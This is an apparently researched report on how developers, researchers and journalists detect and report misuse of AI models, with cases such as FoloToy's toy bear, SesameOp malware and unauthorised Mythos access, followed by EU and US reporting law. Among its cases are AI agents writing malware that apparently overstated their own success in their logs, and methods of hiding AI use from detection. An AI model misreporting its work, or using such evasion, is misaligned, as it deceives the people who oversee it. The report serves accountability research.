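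A model that trains on such text learns some of the same preferences. Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta showed this in 2024, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Given the suspect model's weights, they could detect such training with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. Relayed answers would carry the full watermark, while answers from a model trained on them would carry a weaker one, so the strength of the signal could help distinguish relaying from training. A model whose training data included a few of Claude's answers from the web might show a very faint trace or none.

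Watermarks are limited as evidence because only someone with the key can check for them, so outsiders would have to trust the developer or persuade it to share the key with an auditor. A laboratory could also weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the text before training on it. The laboratory might well notice the mark, since MET could often detect watermarked models without the key. The developer also has to add the watermark before the misuse happens.

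Developers can also train a model to give a secret response to a secret question, as Pasquini and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. This would help identify a relayed or stolen copy of the model. But a new model trained on ordinary conversations with the original would be unlikely to learn the secret, because the question would seldom come up.

### Screening many services

Suppose a researcher tests 200 services that claim to run their own models, and four of the services secretly resell Claude. The test catches 95% of hidden resellers and wrongly flags 5% of honest services. On average, it will flag 3.8 of the four resellers and 9.8 of the 196 honest services. Only about 28% of the roughly 14 flagged services will be reselling Claude.

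The test is 19 times as likely to flag a cheating service as an honest one (95% against 5%), but honest services still produce most of the flags because there are far more of them, as with honest accounts and the volume alarm for distillation. At the false-alarm rate LLMmap had in KBF's plain trial, 5 in 16, about 65 services would be flagged and only 6% of the flags would be right. Results from the reseller market are easier to believe because cheating seems to be common there. KBF's field trial flagged seven of 28 endpoints, whereas a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced only one or two flags if all 28 had been honest.

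A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Running a different test with the same error rates on the 14 flagged services would leave about four flagged, of which 88% would be real resellers. But an honest service with an unusual system prompt might fail both tests for the same reason. If half of the wrongly flagged services were like that, about nine would stay flagged, and only 41% would be real resellers. Repeating the same test would be even worse, so it makes sense to choose a second test that works differently. For example, KBF's factual questions could be followed by the random phrase and a search of the developer's logs.

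## What evidence do downstream users leave outside the developer's systems?

Black-box tests only work on a service that outsiders can query, and many people who misuse a model don't run such a service. But the results of misuse usually end up in something outside the developer's systems that other people can examine, such as a toy, a piece of malware or a propaganda video. Sometimes a participant talks to a journalist or publishes a paper. This evidence doesn't come from the developer's logs, so it can corroborate them independently.

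### A talking teddy bear

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four toys that hold conversations through AI chatbots. The researchers fully tested three, because the fourth could not keep an internet connection. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how they asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They started with brief exchanges, then held conversations of ten minutes to an hour because chatbots' safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on.

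The worst results came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In long conversations it discussed sex in explicit detail and raised sexual topics that the testers hadn't mentioned.

PIRG identified Kumma's model from the product itself, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default and let owners choose other models on a web page. The makers of the other toys disclosed less. Curio, which makes a toy rocket, listed OpenAI and Perplexity in its fine print among the companies that might receive a child's information, without naming a model. PIRG did not test whether the makers' statements were true.

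The answers varied between conversations, so PIRG presented them only as a sample. The testers were adults, and in one conversation they prompted the toy persistently. The tests show what Kumma would say to a determined user, but they don't show what any child had heard. They still raised a question under OpenAI's usage policy, which requires companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual content. Before publication, OpenAI pointed PIRG to this policy and said it monitored its services for violations.

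PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week "for violating our policies", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). The suspension is good evidence that FoloToy was using OpenAI's models, since OpenAI had an account to suspend. It is weaker evidence about the conversations PIRG reported, because OpenAI may have relied on PIRG's transcripts rather than checking its own logs, in which case its finding isn't independent.

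News reports also blamed OpenAI for too much. OPB said the toy, Kumma, had given details on how to find and ignite matches, but the detailed answer about lighting a match that PIRG quoted came after the testers had switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral. The explicit sexual conversations did come from GPT-4o, so the case against FoloToy hardly changes. But when a product lets its owner choose the model, harmful output can be blamed on the wrong developer.

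FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit, according to Futurism. FoloToy's AI teddy bear, Kumma, went back on sale about a week later (Engadget, *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*). In December, PIRG found that the bear's behaviour had improved.

### Which model does the bear use now?

In March 2026 PIRG reported that FoloToy was still advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. OpenAI told the group that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* gives three possible explanations: FoloToy's claim is false, the company has opened a new account under another name, or it is using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. FoloToy could also be buying access through a reseller or a cloud host, in which case both companies' statements could be true. A black-box test of FoloToy's bear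 might show whether the toy was using GPT-5.1, but not how FoloToy got access to the model.

PIRG tested how easily a banned company could return. Its researchers signed up as developers with five AI companies, and only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was meant for minors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. The test makes a new account a plausible explanation, but it isn't evidence that FoloToy opened one. Anthropic's questions wouldn't stop a dishonest applicant, though they would leave a false answer on record.

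A second toy, the Alilo Smart AI bunny for children aged three and up, "purports to be powered" by a small OpenAI model, according to Futurism. OpenAI said that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain, according to a December 2025 Ars Technica article, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI's records would look the same whether a toymaker had bought access through an intermediary or had falsely advertised an OpenAI model.

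### An access key inside malware

A program that uses a developer's API must carry a key that identifies an account, or be able to obtain one. If the program is malware, an analyst may find the key, and the developer can look up the account.

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team investigated a break-in where the intruders had been inside the network for several months. The team found a backdoor, a program that lets intruders keep control of a computer, and it contained an OpenAI key. Microsoft couldn't see the account behind the key, and OpenAI probably had little reason to notice the account because it had made only a few requests. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) reports that Microsoft passed on its findings and OpenAI then found and disabled the key and the account.

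The intruders used a storage feature of OpenAI's service to pass encrypted instructions to the malware and collect its results, apparently without using a model. Traffic to a well-known company presumably looked less suspicious than traffic to an unknown server. Anyone who found the API key and looked no further might well have reported AI-powered malware, but OpenAI's review found that the account had not used any models or other services beyond limited API calls.

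Only Microsoft has described OpenAI's half of the investigation, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. Neither company had an obvious reason to invent this result, though, because the story would have been more striking if a model had been involved. Microsoft wrote that the intruders were "believed" to have used the account, which is a sensible qualification because a key found in malware may have been stolen from an innocent customer.

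### Matching accounts to attacks

When malware contains no API key, security firms and a developer can each hold part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote in Chinese and asked for help with phishing emails and malware. Two security firms, Volexity and Proofpoint, were already tracking overlapping activity through the attacks themselves.

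In at least one case, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages. Some of the code the operators worked on resembled malware that two firms had described. The email address is the stronger evidence because unrelated groups are unlikely to share an account, whereas many groups write in Chinese and take an interest in Taiwan's chip industry. OpenAI closed the accounts and gave technical details to industry partners.

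OpenAI was more cautious about some Korean-language accounts. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against foreign diplomatic missions in South Korea that the security firm Trellix had reported. The language, working hours and subjects all fitted what the security industry knows of North Korean hackers. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware Trellix described, and said it could not make the attribution independently. That caution seems right, since many people share the same language and working hours.

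Prompts inside malware can also mislead. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), PromptLock was most likely an academic proof of concept. ESET was right that the program used a model, but the program was not evidence that criminals had attacked anyone with it.

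### An influence operation seen from both sides

People who run influence operations have to publish their work, so outsiders can study the operations without a developer's help, though outsiders can seldom tell which model wrote a post. The developer sees the prompts but can't easily tell what happened to the output.

OpenAI first wrote about the operation it calls "Stop News" in October 2024. The operators were based in Russia and ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI banned their accounts, but the operators were back by 2025. They typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text, asked for a video script and then had the script translated into French. OpenAI found some of these scripts in YouTube videos, including on a channel linked to the operation's website for African readers. Only OpenAI could match these public videos to the prompts.

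In one match, a caption in a TikTok video contained a French grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and that no French speaker had checked it. The operators also used ChatGPT to write prompts for a video generator, and an artificial newsreader appeared in many of the videos. OpenAI could not establish which companies' tools had made the clips.

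VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, studied the same operation through the content the operation published. It reported that the use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. OpenAI had also seen a much smaller share of image requests, which by itself could have meant that the operators had switched to another company's image generator. VIGINUM's observation makes that less likely, although the agency would have missed any images that no longer looked artificial.

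The outside research also corrected a mistake by OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI had rated the operation Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence campaign has spread, largely because the operators seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with websites in Britain. VIGINUM and open-source researchers showed that these partnerships were probably fictional, because the operators had used flaws in the sites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating. OpenAI could hardly have discovered this from its own logs, since a request for an article looks the same whether or not a partner has agreed to publish it.

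Public engagement counts also suggested a small audience. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos did better, with the most popular at 63,300 views on TikTok, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had cited or shared them.

The French agency VIGINUM had read OpenAI's 2024 report and may have relied on it to decide which websites belonged together, so its work is not wholly independent of OpenAI's. But its findings about how the articles got onto the British sites are independent, because they came from examining the sites.

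Developers can also connect their cases through what they publish. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to people OpenAI had banned the year before, and credited Anthropic's detailed report for the connection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says operators may use different models at different stages of their work, so the prompts may be split among several developers. When OpenAI bans accounts and names what they promoted, outsiders can investigate it. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, named the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel.

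### The people who showed Mythos to a reporter

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to a dozen named partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had been using Mythos without permission since the day of the announcement.

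The group used a private Discord channel to collect information about unreleased models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped, and that the group guessed the model's address from how Anthropic had named others. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group learned Anthropic's habits from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so they count as one source for the central claim.

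Members of the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Screenshots are weak evidence because anyone can edit an image or put the word "Mythos" at the top of a page. A live demonstration is much harder to fake, particularly if the reporter chooses the questions, but it doesn't prove that the model answering is the one claimed. Tests that compare a service with a genuine model would have been little use to a journalist, who had no authorised copy of Mythos. One way round this would have been to set a task that no public model could do.

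A demonstration on one day also can't show when the access began or what the group had done with it. The group said it acted out of curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic or the contractor could check this against their logs, if they kept them, but outsiders have to rely on the group's account.

The participants' account is still fairly credible. They admitted to something that could get one of them fired, and people rarely make such admissions falsely. Their working demonstration also shows that they weren't only boasting, as members of a club devoted to secret models might want to.

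Anthropic told Bloomberg it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Anthropic didn't quite confirm the story, but it didn't dispute it either, and it probably would have if it had found the claim to be false. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access at publication, so Anthropic had either not noticed the group or not yet shut it out.

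People who come forward are unlikely to be typical of those who gain access. Someone who got into Mythos out of curiosity has much less to lose by talking than someone who used it to break into a bank. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, then "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence, and the group's success doesn't show that anyone else got in. But it makes quieter intrusions more plausible, and those intruders would not have talked to Bloomberg or anyone else.

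### Chinese military research on Llama

Mythos ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so they could search for the intruders and shut them out. Meta could not do this with Llama, its family of open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper published that June by Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had built a model called ChatBIT by training an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model further on military material. They intended it to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions.

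Meta's rules at the time prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Meta had no account to close or logs to search, because the researchers needed only a copy of the model.

The researchers published this evidence themselves. It is strong evidence that the project depended on an American company, since Chinese military researchers have no obvious reason to pretend that it did. It is weaker evidence of how well ChatBIT worked. The researchers reported that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this. They had trained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for a language model. The paper also didn't show that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

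A few days after the report, Meta said it would make Llama available to American defence agencies and contractors, so its objection was to who was using the model. The paper clearly identified the users because the researchers had listed their employers. If they had left out either Llama or their affiliations, outsiders might have had no evidence of the misuse.

Leaked files can fill that gap, but only by luck. Sophos notes that leaked chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, confirmed that its members used AI to write scripts. Criminals can also choose downloadable models, which leave no provider with a record of their prompts. In July 2026, researchers at the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose labels implied they no longer refused harmful requests. Users had downloaded them over 22 million times in 30 days, according to ThreatDown's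 *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of crime, since one person can download a model many times and many users only want fewer refusals.

### Why a lack of traces says little

Sophos, which protects the computers of more than 625,000 organisations, concluded in 2026 that proving the use of AI in an attack "remains operationally difficult". It also judged that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can show. Sophos has an interest in making attacks sound common, but its argument is based on where AI use leaves traces and doesn't depend on trusting the company.

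In the case Sophos studied most closely, STAC6994, its analysts found an unauthorised device on a customer's network in May 2026. About a dozen AI agents on the device were writing malware and testing it against security products, including Sophos's own. The attacker ran the agents through Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, and one of them used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents had produced nearly 80 modules, and Sophos estimated that they had cut weeks of work to days. The same attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

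Sophos learned about the agents only because the attacker had left the entire development setup on a device that its analysts could examine. The analysts found no sign of AI in the deployed malware itself, so a victim or investigator who had only that program would have seen no evidence of AI.

The agents reported near-universal success against the security products in their own records on the device, but Sophos's analysts thought the evidence did not fully support this. As with any other source, an investigator has to grade the reliability of an AI agent's log separately from its content.

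Users can also remove traces on purpose. Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI caught a scam network asking ChatGPT to remove them. Anyone who relied on that sign would then have mistaken the scammers' messages for human writing.

Each type of evidence can therefore be missing when misuse has happened, or present when it hasn't:

| Evidence | How misuse could leave none | What else could produce it |
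|---|---|---|
| A product that names its model | The maker hides its supplier | False advertising |
| A key or prompt in malware | AI helped to write the code but isn't in it | A stolen key, or a research prototype |
| Signs of AI in published text or video | The operator edits them out | An honest user of the same tools |
| A participant's account | Everyone involved stays quiet | A boast or a grudge |
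| A paper that names the model | The researchers omit it or don't publish | An experiment that nobody put to use |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator thinks it equally likely that an intruder did or didn't use AI, that AI use leaves a trace in the victim's network 10% of the time, and that something mistaken for a trace turns up 1% of the time when the intruder didn't use AI. Finding an apparent trace gives a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of AI use from 50% to 91%. Finding nothing gives a ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and lowers the probability only to 48%.

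Finding no trace of AI is stronger evidence if the investigator can search the computer on which the intruder wrote the malware. If AI use would leave a trace there 90% of the time, finding nothing gives a ratio of about 0.10, and the probability of AI use falls to 9%. So "we found no evidence of AI" can be strong evidence against AI use or almost none, depending on which computers the investigators could search.

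## Who has to report misuse, and where can others report it?

Partners and customers often hold the traces of misuse on their own computers, but they seldom have to tell anyone what they find. The laws that come closest to requiring them to are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As of December 2026, none of these obliges a partner or customer to tell the developer about misuse that has caused no recorded incident.

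### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which put an AI system or model on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use a system in their work. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with such a system must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer in that time, the deployer takes over the provider's duty to report. Under the European Union's *Article 73*, providers have up to 15 days to report to a national authority, ten days after a death, and two days for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure.

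The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Rights breaches are the closest to hidden misuse, since a company can monitor its critics unlawfully without injuring anyone. But the Commission's draft guidance would count only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, to spare authorities reports that need no action. It would also leave out harm from a user's "wrong, unexpected use". Article 26 requires deployers to warn of some risks before any incident, but only risks that arise when they follow the provider's instructions, which people who misuse a system usually don't.

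A deployer's report might never reach the model's developer, even if the deployer meets its obligations. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model and sells it under its own name, the firm is the tool's provider. Its clients would report to the firm, and the firm would report to a national authority. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell OpenAI. The Act does require a written agreement between the firm and its model supplier, but that agreement is meant to give the firm the information and technical access it needs to comply, so the information flows from the developer to the firm.

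Deployers don't have these duties yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on sale by then will fall under the rules only if their makers change them substantially. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems have not, so it is hard to see whom it binds today.

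The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably would not have covered Unit 8200 or the Pentagon even if the high-risk rules had taken effect on time.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers one less reason not to report. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out.

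Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories agree to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give downstream developers, users and others a clear way to report them. Partners and customers may use that channel but don't have to.

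The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over most systems whose model and product come from the same company, as with ChatGPT. It can inspect offices in the EU, question staff and order a company to keep data. Such an order could preserve later conversations, but couldn't recover those already discarded under a zero data retention arrangement. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the company, so the decisions could become good evidence for outsiders. If another company has built the product, national authorities remain in charge.

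A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have adequate safeguards to prevent this and to "correct observed or reported misuse". Nobody has a duty to send these providers reports, but they have a reason to read any they receive, because ignoring them could contribute to a breach.

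### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act was amended to be closer to SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

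Both require reports of "critical safety incidents". In the text published by the New York State Senate, these include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Critical safety incidents also include theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model, if either causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

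FoloToy's bear, the dating apps and the unauthorised use of Mythos fall well short of this, as far as anyone has reported. The strike on the school in Minab killed enough people to pass the first threshold, but nobody has shown that a model acted there without human oversight, and both states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
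|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer to provider, then authorities | Immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance) | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to a national authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in the gravest cases | Formally August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
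| SB 53 | Frontier developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developer to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

California and New York both shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Otherwise, California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. This makes it harder in New York to delay a report by putting off a formal conclusion. Under either law, a developer that can't see its partners' traffic will have little to report.

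Neither state requires partners or customers to report misuse. *From Transparency to Oversight*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, notes that RAISE doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as such. It describes the version before the amendments, but the new text still requires only frontier developers to report incidents.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to both California and New York. Under California's SB 53, officials must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's law has the same wording. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, though California will share them with legislators and the governor, perhaps with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later, but both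 will contain only anonymised totals. A journalist who wants to know whether a developer reported a particular case will therefore have to ask the developer.

### What contracts add

Contracts cover partners and customers that these laws don't. But a contract that makes a customer responsible for its users' compliance, as Anthropic's terms do, doesn't by itself require the customer to report breaches. A customer that finds a user breaking the rules can meet its responsibility by closing the user's account, without telling the developer.

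Most of the notices described in published terms, such as AWS's messages about suspected abuse, go from the supplier to the customer. Software contracts commonly ask customers to report stolen passwords or unauthorised access, which helps suppliers learn about misuse by outsiders but not by the customers themselves. The policy Meta published with its Llama 3 models in 2024 asked people to report any violation, but Meta had little way of noticing if they didn't.

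Large partners negotiate their contracts privately, so outsiders can't tell how often developers obtain the right to audit these partners. Even a broad audit right might achieve little if the auditor can't open the customer's files, as in Microsoft's review of Unit 8200.

A contract could require a partner to tell the developer, within a few days, about any serious breach it finds. This would be useful where the partner isn't the culprit, as with the cloud hosts and zero-retention partners that the operators of the life-science platform used. It would also make silence itself a breach, which is easier to prove than complicity. But guilty partners are unlikely to report themselves, and partners might stop looking for breaches to avoid having to report them. Confidentiality is also a problem for banks and hospitals. A sensible clause would probably cover only serious misuse and let the partner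 withhold the text of conversations at first.

### Reporting to the developer

Anyone can usually report misuse to a developer through a web form or email address. From January 2027, New York will require frontier developers to publish a way to contact them with each new frontier model they release. A report is most useful if it includes something the developer can search for, such as a domain name, the exact time of a request or an account key like the one in the SesameOp malware. It also needs to arrive before the developer deletes the relevant conversations.

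Journalists and researchers have a reason to withhold some of their evidence, however. If they send everything they know, the developer's confirmation may rest only on what they sent, as may have happened with FoloToy. A reporter who knows when a test conversation took place could leave out the time and ask the developer to supply it. A correct answer would have to come from the developer's own records. This works only if the report still includes enough detail for the developer to find the account.

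Reporting can also warn the culprit, because developers often have to ask the partner what happened. Anthropic's question to Palantir reached the Pentagon, and a less scrupulous customer might have deleted its records. An investigator should therefore preserve copies of the evidence before contacting anyone.

### Protection for employees

Insiders supplied much of the evidence in the cases of 2025 and 2026, and SB 53 protects some of them. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, a frontier developer may not silence or punish "covered employees" who take certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists. According to FindLaw, a covered employee is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower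 Protections in SB 53* explains that these employees are protected when they report catastrophic risks even if no law has been broken, while other employees are protected only when they report violations of the law. It adds that the number of covered employees is uncertain, and that the protection applies only to employment contracts under California law.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Officers and directors must also receive quarterly summaries of employees' disclosures, except those that accuse them. Executives who rely on assurances from a distant office, as Microsoft's did, could learn more from these summaries than from interviews.

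New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent of the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts those protections with New York's requirement that developers register and disclose corporate information.

Most people who know about a partner's misuse work for the partner, which usually isn't a frontier developer. In California they can still rely on section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that SB 53 left that section intact. But it protects people who report breaches of the law, and much undisclosed misuse breaks only a usage policy. An engineer who reveals that her employer resells Claude without permission might have no protection. Internal channels such as Microsoft's staff portal can accept reports about company policy, but any protection they promise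 depends on the employer keeping its word.

The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in that it covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. The AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. It also does not cover purely contractual breaches.

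### Protection for researchers

Outside researchers have less protection than employees, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act protects people who test a developer's products. Good tests may break the terms of service, because a researcher may need to provoke a chatbot into a forbidden answer, open an account without revealing its purpose, or buy access from an unauthorised reseller. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

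Developers commonly promise not to take legal action against people who follow set rules when reporting security flaws. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers should extend such promises to good-faith research on safety and misuse, and should also protect researchers from losing their accounts. Protecting accounts matters because a ban can end a project without any lawsuit. Developers reasonably worry that people caught misusing a model would claim to be researchers. Requiring researchers to register their plans with an independent body beforehand would address much of this concern.

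Researchers who depend on the developer's goodwill are also less independent. A company that decides whose access to restore can favour researchers who are polite about its products, so readers should ask what permission a tester had and who could revoke it.

### Sharing between developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also shared information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect and block Chinese companies that distil their models, according to the OECD's *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies*. This is plausible, but the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports.

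Sharing makes sense because a customer banned by one developer can move to another the same day. But the forum is of little help to a journalist, and it doesn't require the developers' customers to report anything.

Sharing also makes developers' later accusations less independent of each other. Developers could reduce this problem by recording what each had found, and when, before exchanging notes. They could then state in an accusation which evidence came first and which came from a partner. OpenAI and Anthropic have not done this for Moonshot.

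### Incident databases

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and groups those that seem to describe the same event. Software then labels the event an "incident" if harm has happened or a "hazard" if harm is only plausible. Each entry carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* summarizes Chinese companies' alleged extraction of Claude's abilities and an accidental leak of Anthropic's source code. But the explanation for its hazard label discusses military use of Claude, the government's exclusion of Anthropic and a court injunction. The software seems to have combined articles about different events or judged the entry by the wrong article. The label therefore doesn't support the extraction claim, because it is based on a dispute with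 the Pentagon.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which is run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Submissions are usually links to news articles, and editors decide whether each describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Entries typically introduce the companies involved with the word "Alleged", which is accurate because the editors check that a report fits the database's definition of an incident but don't interview the sources or inspect a developer's logs.

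Either database would normally list an allegation whether the article behind it was true or false, so an entry adds almost no evidence once an investigator has read the article (its likelihood ratio is about 1). Five articles under one entry may be no better evidence than one if four of them repeat the first (circular reporting). The databases are still useful for finding the earliest article and similar allegations against the same company.

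Official reports could make circular sourcing harder to detect. The European Commission wants incident reporting under the AI Act to align with the OECD's monitor, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, and developers that sign the code of practice agree to watch incident databases. A developer might find an entry in one, be unable to check it because a partner holds the logs, and report it to the AI Office as a precaution. A regulator would then have a news article, a database entry and a company's report, all based on the same unnamed source. To avoid this, the developer should state in its report where it learned of the incident and which of its own records, if any, support the claim.
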